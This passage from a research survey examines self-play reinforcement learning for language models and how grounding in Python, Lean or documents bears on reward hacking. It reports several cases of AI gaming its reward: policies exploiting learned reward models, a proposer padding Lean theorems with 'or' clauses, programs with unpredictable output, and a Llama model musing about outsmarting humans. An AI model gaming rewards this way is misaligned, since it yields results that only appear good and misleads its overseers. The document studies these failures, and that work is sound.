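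Hughes and colleagues argue that a self-improving system will eventually have to test its knowledge against a source of evidence, because a fixed dataset cannot supply endless new knowledge. They mention code interpreters and simulated environments as useful tools. They are rather optimistic about learned scorers, and cite Self-Rewarding Language Models among the signs that models can provide feedback in place of people. They mention specification gaming only as a general risk of open-ended agents, not as a reason to prefer one kind of score. The citation therefore supports looking for evidence outside the model, but not the claim about reward hacking.

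Schaul, one of the co-authors, came much closer to that claim a few months later. In *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024), he writes that a reward model trained on human preferences is exploitable, may become misaligned in the long run and is weak on unfamiliar data. He adds that feedback from AI models is especially exploitable when the inputs can shift, as they do in task-setting self-play. Training cannot solve the problem by itself, he explains, because reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct behaviour but does not correct the feedback.

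Schaul illustrates good feedback with an imaginary system that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved at the time. The system has a fixed collection of theorems and conjectures and earns a reward of 1 each time Lean accepts a new proof of one of them. It can also invent lemmas, or intermediate results, but these earn nothing on their own. If each proved lemma earned a point, the system could collect unlimited reward by proving that 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3 and so on, and it would learn almost nothing even though every verdict was correct.

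Schaul's paper is about closed systems and does not conclude that learning needs contact with the outside world. He proposes using many narrow language games, each with a scoring rule reliable enough for that game. Besides good feedback, he says the system needs enough computing power and a sufficiently broad range of data. The data must be broad because even perfect feedback cannot reinforce a good answer that the model never tries.

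### DeepSeek-R1's choice of rewards

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two language models that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained to reason through reinforcement learning. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would have required more computation and a more complicated system.

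The first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, received rule-based rewards. A program compared its final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, or ran its code against a set of tests. An equally weighted reward scored the format of the response. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. The KL penalty was weak (0.001), and the researchers replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, so the policy could move far from its starting point. Its accuracy still improved.

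This was not self-play, because the questions came from a fixed collection, but it does show that a policy can withstand heavy optimisation against rule-based rewards. The rules checked only the answer and the format, so R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the second model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

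For general requests such as writing, which rules could not grade, DeepSeek used two learned reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because it had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. In its example, the helpfulness reward rose while results on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, fell.

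The example is ambiguous. The helpfulness model had learned from comparisons on non-reasoning questions and had not been trained to judge competitive programming. The results might have fallen because the policy learned to exploit the reward model, as DeepSeek believes, or because it lost programming ability while becoming more helpful in other ways. A separate measure of helpfulness would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

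The short period with learned rewards seems to have been useful. During the final stage, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 62.1 to 87.6 per cent, and its Codeforces rating rose from 1,746 to 2,029. Rule-based rewards were also active in this stage, so the gains cannot all be attributed to the learned ones, but 400 steps with learned rewards evidently did not ruin the model. *DeepSeek-R1* therefore supports using rules wherever they are available and being cautious about how long to train on a learned reward.

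### Silver and Sutton's era of experience

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the textbook that discusses Samuel's program, made a broader case in their 2025 essay "Welcome to the Era of Experience". They make four predictions about future AI agents (*[Notes] Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025)). The agents will learn from long streams of experience instead of short exchanges. They will act in and observe an environment, not only converse. They will plan and reason about experience, and not solely in human terms. Their rewards will come from their experience of the environment "rather than coming from human prejudgement".

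The last prediction contrasts consequences with opinions. A reward model trained on human comparisons could score an AI system's diet plan before anyone had tried it. A reward from experience might instead depend on whether someone who followed the plan had lower blood pressure afterwards. This contrast differs from the one between rules and neural networks. Silver and Sutton are mainly concerned with how human judgement could limit what a system learns, and none of the four predictions is about reward hacking.

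An external environment helps mainly with getting accurate feedback, which is a separate problem from choosing the right thing to measure. A reward based on consequences can still be the wrong one. For example, training on blood pressure alone would favour any treatment that lowered it, including one that did harm in other ways. The essay *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* accepts Silver and Sutton's forecast of a new class of AI but strongly disputes their view that it is straightforward to make such systems follow instructions or care about people.

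### How Absolute Zero works

Absolute Zero applies the argument to task-setting self-play, with Python as the environment. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, use one language model as both proposer and solver. The model's training before self-play included a great deal of human text, but during self-play it receives no human-written questions or answers. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\tau,\,(x,y^{\star})}\big[\,r_{\text{propose}}(\tau,\pi_\theta)+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,r_{\text{solve}}(y,y^{\star})\,]\,\big]\Big]$$

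where θ stands for the model's parameters. Training follows the usual loop between proposer and solver. Here *z* is usually a handful of earlier tasks, and τ is the new task that the proposer writes after seeing them. Python runs τ and turns it into a question *x* with a correct answer *y*\*, then compares the solver's answer *y* with *y*\*. The coefficient λ sets how much the solver's reward counts relative to the proposer's.

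Python therefore supplies both the correct answer and the grade, so the proposer can generate questions that are too hard for it to solve.

Each task comes from a program, an input and the output the program returns for that input. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing.

| Task type | The solver receives | The solver provides | Python checks that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Program and input | Output | The output matches the real one |
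| Abduction | Program and output | Input | The program returns the given output for this input |
| Induction | Some input–output pairs and a description | Program | The program also works on hidden pairs |

Suppose the proposer writes a program that returns `sorted(x)[-2]` and the input [3, 1, 4, 1, 5]. The program sorts the list into [1, 1, 3, 4, 5] and returns the second-to-last number, which is 4. Python runs it and stores 4 as the correct output.

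In the deduction task, the solver is given the program and the list and has to predict the output, 4. Python will reject its answer if it skips the sort and answers 1, or if it takes the last number instead of the second to last and answers 5.

In the abduction task, the solver sees the program and the output 4 and has to find an input that produces it. The original list works, and so does [4, 9], because its second-to-last number is also 4. Python runs the program on the solver's list, so it accepts any correct answer, not only the proposer's. It rejects [4, 2], which sorts to [2, 4] and gives 2, and [4], which is too short and causes an error.

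Running two programs in Python can show that they differ, but not which one better fits a description. For an induction task, the proposer might describe the same program as "return the second-largest number". Suppose the solver writes a program that returns the largest number below the maximum. The two programs agree on [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], but on [5, 5, 1] the original returns 5 and the solver's returns 1. If the hidden pairs include that second list, Python rejects the solver's program, even though the program follows a reasonable reading of the description.

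### Checking the tasks

Before a proposal becomes a task, it has to pass three checks.

The first is validity. Python runs the program on the input, and the program must finish without an error and return something.

The second check, for safety, rejects programs that use certain Python modules, including ones that can start other programs or change system settings. This protects the computer. It also supports the premise that training cannot change the checker's verdicts, because a program that could alter the checker would let the model influence its own scores. The solver's answers carry a similar risk, because the checker inserts each answer into a short Python script and runs it.

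The third check is for determinism, meaning that the program always returns the same output. It works like Pu and colleagues' strict data gate, which compares two runs of each program. Two runs can miss some randomness, since a program that returns one of four numbers at random will return the same number twice a quarter of the time. The list of banned modules removes the usual sources of randomness, but others remain. In the published script, both runs take place in the same Python process, so a program can pass if its output changes only when Python restarts, as Python's built-in hash of a piece of text does by default.

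Without this check, the proposer could earn reward for tasks like the hidden coin toss described earlier, from which the solver learns nothing even when Python grades every answer correctly.

### The rewards

The solver attempts each task eight times, and the proposer receives the usual learnability reward of 1 − *s*, where *s* is the solve rate. If the solver answered the deduction task above correctly in two of its eight attempts, the proposer would receive 0.75.

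Zhao and colleagues write that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. For any one set of eight attempts, this is not quite right, since a single correct answer earns 0.875. But a very hard task usually gets no correct answers at all and earns nothing. If the solver's chance of success on each attempt is *p* and the attempts are independent, the proposer's average reward is

$$(1-p)-(1-p)^8$$

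The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail.

| Solver's chance of success | Proposer's average reward |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 12.5% | 0.53 |
| 25% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.25 |

The average is highest when *p* is about 26 per cent, so over many tasks the formula favours problems the solver gets right about one time in four.

The solver earns 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for an answer in the wrong format. The proposer also loses points for proposals that fail the checks. To calculate the update, the system compares each reward with the average for the same role and task type, which gives six averages. GRPO would compare it only with the rewards for other answers to the same question.

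Absolute Zero uses no KL penalty. Language Self-Play used one for both roles, and some of its early runs still degenerated into nonsense. The two systems differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but Absolute Zero's stability without a penalty is what we would expect if the argument for correct verdicts is right.

### Results and ablations

Zhao and colleagues trained several models and tested them on three programming and six mathematics benchmarks. The overall score is the average of the programming and mathematics averages.

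| Starting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B Coder | 35.0 | 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B Coder | 40.1 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0 | 19.2 |

For the 7-billion-parameter coder model, the average score on programming benchmarks rose from 56.6 to 61.6, and the average on mathematics benchmarks rose from 23.9 to 39.1. None of the benchmarks contributed to the reward, and every task the model made for itself involved Python, so the improvement in mathematics is good evidence that the model learned more than how to pass Absolute Zero's own checks.

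The model also scored 1.8 points higher overall than the best comparable model trained on human-selected problems, which scored 48.6. That lead is small enough to treat with caution, since each AIME benchmark has only 30 problems and one more correct answer adds about 0.3 points to the overall score. Llama-3.1-8B, however, scored lower after Absolute Zero (19.2) than after training on human-selected mathematics problems (20.5).

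Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system, using the general 7-billion-parameter model.

| Version | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 46.8 |
| Proposer writes tasks but receives no training | 45.4 |
| No induction tasks | 43.8 |
| Proposer sees no earlier tasks | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 43.3 |

The starting model scored 39.8, so 5.6 of the 7 points gained remained when only the solver was trained. A varied supply of tasks seems to have mattered more than training the proposer to choose them. Because training the proposer had a fairly small effect over the 500 steps, the experiment also provides only limited evidence about proposers that exploit a scorer.

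The reward from running Python did not measure everything a designer might care about. While inventing a task, Llama-3.1-8B wrote that the aim was to outsmart "intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers call this an "uh-oh moment" and recommend further work on safety. The reward depended on whether the program ran and how often the solver succeeded, so it did not penalize such reasoning.

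### The missing comparison with a learned reward model

Zhao and colleagues describe learned reward models as "prone to hacking" and present the environment as a way to avoid the problem, but they do not test this claim. Every self-play run in the paper uses Python to mark the answers. The versions in the appendix add a task type, change the starting programs, or add rewards for complex or varied programs, but none of them replaces Python with a learned reward model.

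The references do not fill the gap. The sentence containing the phrase cites three works together for all its criticisms of earlier self-play methods, which also include narrow domains and fixed functions. AlphaZero worked in a narrow domain and took its reward from the rules. SPIN always favours a human answer over the model's own, so it is a poor example of a policy hacking a reward model. SPC uses self-play to train a critic on tasks that people selected.

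The paper's results include a small comparison between learned and rule-based rewards, taken from a separate project, AceCoder. AceCoder trained two models on the same 22,000 programming examples, once with a reward model and once with rules. This was ordinary reinforcement learning with no proposer.

| Starting model | Before | With a reward model | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 46.7 | 47.9 | 46.2 |
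| Qwen2.5-7B Coder | 40.2 | 42.4 | 44.3 |

The reward model did 1.7 points better in one case and 1.9 points worse in the other. With rules, the Instruct model finished slightly below its starting score. AceCoder generated its test cases automatically, so faulty or incomplete tests may have made the rules less reliable than a known correct answer. Differences this small could also be due to chance, and final benchmark scores cannot show whether a policy had begun to exploit its reward.

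Absolute Zero shows that self-play can improve a language model when Python checks the answers. To find out whether a learned reward model would have failed in Python's place, researchers would need to change only the scorer and keep the starting model, the proposer and the number of steps the same.

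## Experiments that add or remove grounding

Two studies come closer to the comparison that *Absolute Zero* lacks. Researchers at Meta trained a self-play system called SPICE with and without a collection of documents, and Pu and colleagues switched a data gate on and off under several rewards.

### Taking questions from documents

*SPICE* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses one model as both proposer and solver. The proposer reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical, and writes a question and its answer. The solver sees only the question, and a rule-based program compares its answer with the proposer's. So that the program can do this, each question either offers four choices or asks for a number, an expression or a short piece of text.

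The solver makes eight attempts. If *p* is the share that match the proposer's answer, the proposer's reward is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

This equals 1 when four of the eight attempts succeed, 0.82 when two do, 0.37 when one does and 0.04 when none does. The proposer loses 0.1 for a badly formed question.

The documents are meant to solve two problems. A model that generates both questions and answers can train on its own factual errors, and a proposer with no more information than the solver may run out of challenging questions.

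With documents, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 35.8 to 43.9 per cent. (The paper's main results list the full system at 44.9.) Without documents, it rose to 40.7, about 60 per cent of the improvement. Removing the documents removes the source of both the questions and the answers, so this comparison cannot separate their contributions to the 3.2-point difference.

Another test suggests that the subject matter of the documents affects which skills improve. With only mathematical documents, the model gained about 13 points on mathematics and 2 on general reasoning. With only general documents, it gained about 4 points on mathematics and 9 on general reasoning. More accurate answers alone would not produce this pattern.

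The answers are less firmly grounded than the questions, because the model extracts them and nothing outside the model checks them. In one of the paper's examples, the document gives the diameters of the Sun and Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The proposer invented an alien moon that orbits at 374,000 kilometres and asked how far away the star must be for a perfect eclipse. The correct choice, 149.6 million kilometres, appears in the document, but it is correct for this question only because the proposer got the geometry right. If the proposer had made a mistake, the rule-based program could have rejected correct solutions. The proposer can even get the full reward for a question with a wrong recorded answer if the solver gives that wrong answer half the time.

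Liu and colleagues also gave a fixed solver questions from later versions of the proposer, and its success rate fell from 55 to 35 per cent. They conclude that the questions became harder, but more errors in the recorded answers would also lower the rate. The benchmark scores are better evidence that the solver learned something real, because they do not depend on the proposer's answers.

### R-Zero and Absolute Zero on the same models

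The same paper compares two earlier systems on four starting models. R-Zero, whose majority labels became less accurate as it trained, uses nothing from outside the model, while Absolute Zero checks its answers with Python.

| Starting model | Score before | Gain with R-Zero | Gain with Absolute Zero | Gain with SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 3.7 | 4.9 | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 3.3 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
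| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 10.5 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 9.4 | 8.9 | 11.9 |

Absolute Zero leads R-Zero by an average of 0.6 points, and R-Zero did better with OctoThinker-8B. We would expect Absolute Zero to have a clear lead if inaccurate marking were the main obstacle to self-play. The results also vary by benchmark. With Qwen3-4B-Base, Absolute Zero scored 7.5 points higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, while R-Zero scored 10.3 points higher on Minerva, which tests quantitative problem-solving in science and engineering.

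However, the two systems differ in their training algorithms, proposer rewards and kinds of question as well as in their scorers. And because R-Zero got worse after five iterations, the researchers report its best result up to then, whereas Absolute Zero ran for all 640. Reporting R-Zero's peak hides the later decline that grounding is supposed to prevent, so the table compares how much each system gained but not how long it could keep improving.

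Some of the published figures also look odd. With OctoThinker-8B, SPICE's score matches the best score of any other method to the decimal on 7 of the 11 benchmarks. In a separate test of proposer rewards, SPICE with Absolute Zero's reward has exactly the same score on every benchmark as the Absolute Zero system itself. The paper doesn't explain either coincidence, so small differences between its systems deserve little weight.

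### Separating the tasks from the marks

Pu and colleagues varied the tasks and the rewards separately. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base for up to 700 steps to predict the output of short Python programs that the same model had written. Each run combined three choices:

- **Data gate.** When the gate is on, only programs that pass the two-run check enter training. When it is off, any proposal in a readable format gets in.
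- **Solver's reward.** The grounded version compares each answer with Python's output. The alternative is a self-consistency reward over 16 answers.
- **Proposer's reward.** The proposer earns more when the solver fails more often. The grounded version measures failure against Python's output, and the ungrounded version against the output that the proposer itself claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators. For example, MAX(x, ADD(x, y)) equals 5 when x is 2 and y is 3. Every valid expression has exactly one whole-number value, and the model had never seen the language.

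The table gives the accuracy of all seven configurations on tasks kept out of training. The model started at 0.14 on Python and 0.53 on the small language.

| Gate | Proposer's reward | Solver's reward | Python | Small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Grounded | Grounded | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Grounded | Grounded | 0.002 | 0.50 |
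| Off | Ungrounded | Grounded | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Grounded | Self-consistency | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Ungrounded | Self-consistency | 0.007 | 0.18 |

A self-consistency reward worked almost as well as grading by Python when the gate was on. But every Python run collapsed with the gate off, including the two in which Python graded the solver's answers. Performance also fell on tests of input prediction and code generation.

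Self-consistency runs without the gate fell well below their starting accuracy in both Python and the small language, so ambiguous outputs cannot fully explain the decline. In Python, the gap between the solver's reward and its actual accuracy approached 1, its maximum, within about 200 steps.

Among runs with a grounded solver reward, only those on Python tasks collapsed. In these runs, the proposer could write programs with no predictable output, such as ones that print Python's built-in hash of a word. Python grades the answers to such tasks accurately, but the solver learns nothing from the grades.

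Uninformative rewards do not fully explain the collapse, however. When every answer to a task earns 0, the model is not updated, so such tasks alone should have left accuracy near 0.14, but it fell to 0.002. The proposer and solver share all their parameters, so training the model to write unpredictable programs may have damaged its ability to solve ordinary ones. Training the proposer and solver as separate networks would test this.

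The gains on the small language are also uncertain. The test had 150 expressions, so each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.04, and the test cannot clearly distinguish the gated runs from the ungated run that reached 0.58. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are too large for sampling error to explain.

### Why a grounded proposer can speed up collapse

The two ungated Python runs with a self-consistency solver differed only in the proposer's reward, and the one with the grounded proposer collapsed in fewer steps. Pu and colleagues call this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox" because checking the proposer's work against reality seemed to make the whole system fail sooner.

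Their explanation is that a grounded proposer writes cleaner programs, so the solver's answers can converge more easily. Under the self-consistency reward, if a program is so confusing that the solver gives 16 different answers, all of them earn the same reward and the model does not change. If the program is clear enough for many answers to agree, the update favours the common answer, as in majority voting.

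This account is plausible but untested. The paper also states that agreement is easiest on ambiguous tasks, which seems to conflict with this account. Both could be true if the model first learns to agree from clear tasks and can then agree on anything in ambiguous ones, but the experiments do not separate these stages.

The paradox also concerns speed, not the final result. Both Python runs ended near zero, and on the small language the grounded proposer finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. With the gate on, the same pairing of a grounded proposer and a self-consistency solver was stable. The finding suggests that grounding the proposer's reward does not correct the solver's.

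### How much the gate can leak

Pu and colleagues also tested a partly open gate, which let in a fraction ε of the programs that failed the check. They used the ungrounded proposer and the self-consistency solver.

| Leak rate ε | What happened on Python |
|---|---|
| 0 | Accuracy 0.674; gap between reward and accuracy in training 0.16 |
| 0.05 | Accuracy 0.668; gap 0.44 |
| 0.20 | Accuracy 0.651 |
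| 0.40 | Accuracy 0.004; average over a mixed set of tests still 0.329, near its start of 0.313 |
| 0.70 | Mixed average 0.305, below its start of 0.316 |

The training reward became misleading long before accuracy fell. Accuracy on the trained task then collapsed somewhere between 0.20 and 0.40, but the mixed average barely changed, so a team that watched only the average could have missed the collapse.

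The share of bad tasks in training depends on both the leak rate and what the proposer writes. At a leak rate of 0.40, 29 per cent of the admitted tasks are bad if half of the proposer's programs fail the check, and 78 per cent are bad if nine in ten fail. A tolerable leak rate can therefore become harmful if the proposer drifts towards bad programs, even if the gate stays the same.

In another run, the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then set the leak rate to 0.05. By step 500, accuracy was 0.481, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. They conclude that loosening the gate does harm even after training has stabilised. But the run with the same leak from the first step averaged 0.668 late in training, and it is unclear why a leak that starts later would do more damage. The discrepancy may reflect variation between runs. The researchers report no repeated runs, so the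 exact thresholds are uncertain too.

Even with a strict gate, the model stopped improving after about step 440. It had improved rapidly for about 160 steps, then more slowly while it reused old tasks. Late in training, fewer than 1 per cent of proposals entered the pool.

### Wrong marks on fixed tasks

These thresholds look severe beside experiments in which the tasks are fixed and only the marks are wrong. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, describe a checker by *Youden's index*, *J*, which is the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. A perfect checker has a *J* of 1, and one that guesses has a *J* of 0. If *p* is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly, their simplified model of GRPO gives

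$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where η is the learning rate and σ(*p*) is the standard deviation of the marks. Every factor except *J* is positive, so wrong answers become rarer when *J* is above 0 and more common when it is below 0. According to this theory, a checker with a positive *J* can slow learning but does not change where it ends.

The researchers tested the theory by randomly altering marks while Qwen2.5-3B trained on about 10,000 Python problems. They ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of the test problems.

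| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | *J* | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 90% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 100% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The direction of learning changed where the theory predicts, but training lasted only 1,410 steps, too few to confirm that noisy and clean marks eventually lead to the same accuracy.

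Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also found considerable tolerance of wrong test results. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short programming problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. The average score stayed within 1 percentage point of clean training when up to 20 per cent of groups were reversed and within about 2 points at 30 per cent, then dropped substantially at 40 per cent. At 20 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and they do not claim a general threshold. Reversing a group's results reverses its update, so at 20 per cent the average update keeps its direction and 60 per cent of its size.

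Pu and colleagues argue that self-play is less tolerant of checker errors. They treat the gate as a checker that accepts every valid task and a fraction ε of invalid ones, so its *J* is 1 − ε. Accuracy collapsed at ε = 0.40, even though *J* was still 0.6. They attribute the collapse to a feedback loop in which bad tasks change the proposer, which then writes more bad tasks.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of feedback, though feedback may well matter. In the fixed-task experiments, *J* describes how accurately a checker marks answers, while in the self-play experiment it describes which tasks enter training, and the marks come from self-consistency. When most of a solver's answers agree on a wrong value, the effective *J* for that question is negative even if the task is valid. Researchers could measure the effect of feedback by training one solver on a fixed set of contaminated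 tasks and another with a proposer that adapts, using the same reward for both.

### Random errors and shared errors

The fixed-task results also depend on the errors being random. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studies wrong answer keys, which repeat the same error every time a question comes up. Zhu and Kang found that at least 16 per cent of the labels marked wrong in an earlier dataset were correct. After removing these, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on wrong labels alone, and its accuracy was 8 to 10 per cent lower than with clean labels. They also corrected 372 of 600 human-written examples for translating questions into database queries. Training on the original set gave accuracy 5 to 12 per cent lower than training on the corrected one.

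Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) argue in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that because a training update combines many questions, unrelated errors tend to cancel out, while errors with a common pattern add up. Using one set of answers from Qwen3-1.7B-Base, they estimated the average update that each of several rewards would produce and compared its direction with that of the update from correct marks. A cosine of 1 means the directions match, and a negative cosine means the reward pushes the model away from the correct update.

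| Reward | Share of marks that are wrong | Estimated cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Correct marks, randomly reversed | 20% | 1.01 |
| Correct marks, reversed according to answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Correct marks, reversed according to answer length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Trained reward model | Not applicable | 0.98 |
| Answer length alone | Not applicable | −0.42 |

(Sampling error can push an estimate slightly above 1.) Errors at the same rate were harmless when random and very damaging when they followed a rule.

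The trained reward model came close to the correct direction, but with a measurable gap. These measurements are from the start of training, before the policy could exploit the reward. In longer runs, even majority voting, which had matched the correct direction almost exactly, produced a worse model than training on correct answers. After 20 steps with Qwen3-4B-Base, majority voting had raised accuracy on a mathematics benchmark from 0.747 to 0.772, while training on correct answers had raised it to 0.845.

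If this explanation is right, a proposer could make a scorer's mistakes more harmful without making them more frequent. It could write many tasks of one kind, so that the errors share a pattern instead of being scattered. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh and varied questions for a related reason, although they did not test a proposer.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced Python execution with a language-model judge that predicted whether each program would pass its tests. They kept the policy and the problems the same, so the experiment compares execution with a learned scorer fairly directly, though without self-play.

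| Scorer during training | Best score when Python ran the tests | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |

Before training, the policy scored 0.487. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the score under Python fell, which suggests reward hacking. With the larger judge, the final score was only 0.015 below the score with execution. The evidence is preliminary because each judge had a single run and the two curves come from different problems, but it suggests that the quality of a learned judge can matter a great deal.

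### What the gate takes from the environment

The experiments with the gate show that validating tasks can matter more than grounding the score, although the usual argument for grounding concentrates on correct rewards. Training on meaningless tasks failed even with a correct reward, whereas an ungrounded reward stayed useful for hundreds of steps when the tasks were valid.

This does not show that self-play can do without an environment, because the gate runs Python and so gave even the configuration with two ungrounded rewards information from outside the model. *Bilevel Coordinated Reflection* (2026), which studies groups of language-model agents, distinguishes such a gate from a *self-contained* one, whose only input is the generated text. If two environments produce identical text but call for different decisions, a self-contained gate cannot distinguish them, however capable its model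 is. The paper's impossibility theorem covers such cases, but not those where the text itself contains everything needed to check an answer, as a complete proof does. SCOPE's gate also helped by rejecting vague or irrelevant tasks, which does not require running any code.

Pu and colleagues claim that a strict gate is sufficient for stability, whatever the reward. Their runs support this only up to 700 steps, and evidence from fixed tasks contradicts it as a general rule. Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote training collapsed even on the DAPO problems, which all have definite answers. Valid tasks may therefore delay collapse without preventing it.

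Later accounts have also described the result imprecisely. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) reports that "collapse is the default when either fails", referring to the gate and the grounding of the reward. But in the original experiments, ungrounded rewards did not cause collapse while the gate was on.

A valid task can still be of little use for training. In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026), the proposer writes optimisation problems, such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule. A problem counts as valid only if an external program can solve it. The proposer also gets a higher reward for problems structured like those the model currently finds moderately difficult. In the paper's tests, this detailed feedback worked better than rewards based only on validity or the solve rate.

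It is unclear how far the findings about the gate extend, because they come from one 4-billion-parameter model and two tasks that both involve predicting a program's output. Essays and research plans may have no equivalent of running a program twice.

None of the seven configurations used a reward model trained on human preferences. Self-consistency is an imperfect substitute, because a model can maximise it by always giving the same answer, whereas exploiting a preference model requires finding outputs that it scores too highly. A preference model also has biases, such as scoring longer answers higher, that a gate admitting only valid tasks would not remove.

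## How self-play is still gamed when the environment checks the answers

Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so a solver that learns from Lean's checks cannot earn reward with a faulty proof. But Lean does not check whether a theorem is worth proving. In task-setting self-play, the proposer chooses the theorems, and it can learn to choose ones that earn it a high reward but teach the solver very little.

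### Making theorems harder with "or"

Bailey and colleagues saw this happen in 2026 when they trained DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a language model that writes proofs in Lean. They wanted it to prove as many as possible of 3,323 target theorems, ranging from school to undergraduate mathematics. In each round, the solver made eight attempts at every target. For each target still unsolved, the proposer wrote a simpler, related theorem, and the solver made eight attempts at that too. Lean checked all the proofs.

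The proposer's basic reward is the usual learnability reward, except that the easiest 30 per cent of theorems in each round get no reward. With only this reward, the proposer increasingly wrote theorems with long conclusions that joined many claims with "or". The change became severe after about 4 million outputs from the model. Theorems with such conclusions eventually made up over 80 per cent of the proposer's output, compared with under 10 per cent of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of a target's.

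Joining claims with "or" can make a statement harder to prove without adding mathematics. Suppose the proposer states that every whole number *n* is even, or has an odd square, or is greater than 100. To prove this, the solver needs only the fact that odd numbers have odd squares. A solver that pursues the claim about 100 wastes the attempt, which lowers the solve rate and raises the proposer's reward.

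This is reward hacking even though no learned model produces the score. The proxy reward is a theorem's difficulty, measured by Lean's verdicts, and the true reward is how much the theorem helps the solver prove the targets. The drifting proposer supplied more solvable theorems for training than one that drifted less, but the solver went on to prove fewer targets.

### A Guide for the proposer

Bailey and colleagues' remedy, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role called the Guide. It is a frozen copy of the starting model, with a little extra training so that it writes its ratings in the right format. The Guide rates a theorem's relevance to the target from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4. It also records a redundancy of 1 if the theorem contains unnecessary assumptions and 0 if it does not. The score is

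$$G=\max\{0,\ \text{relevance}+(2-\text{complexity})+(1-\text{redundancy})\}$$

except that a complexity of 3 or 4 makes it 0 automatically. The proposer's reward is this score multiplied by the learnability reward, which the system then rescales within each round.

Suppose a theorem gets a learnability reward of 0.75. If it has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no redundant assumptions, the Guide's score is 6, and multiplying the two gives 4.5. A theorem with the same solve rate and relevance, but a conclusion that joins several unrelated alternatives, gets 0.

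With the Guide, the theorems stayed close to the targets in length and in their use of "or". To estimate what share of the targets each version would eventually solve, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to its progress. The estimates were 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it. That 1.6-point gap is weak evidence that the Guide helped, because the estimate varied by 1.1 per cent when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The better evidence is that the version with the Guide had solved more targets at every point in training.

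The researchers also tested a proposer that stayed fixed during training and one that had no access to the targets. The table ranks the versions from best to worst.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Proposer learns | Guide | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Best throughout |
| No Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Slightly worse |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Worse again, but better than no self-play |
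| No target | No | Yes | No | No better than training on the targets alone |

A frozen proposer cannot learn to game its reward, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem this proposer wrote and ran short of useful practice. The proposer that kept training helped the solver more, even though it drifted into convoluted theorems.

The proposer without a target was prompted for any non-trivial theorem. It wrote many theorems that were hard for the solver, but none of them helped with the targets. The version with no Guide had the same reward but saw the targets, so its advantage must have come from seeing them. Showing the proposer the targets therefore improved the final result more than the Guide did.

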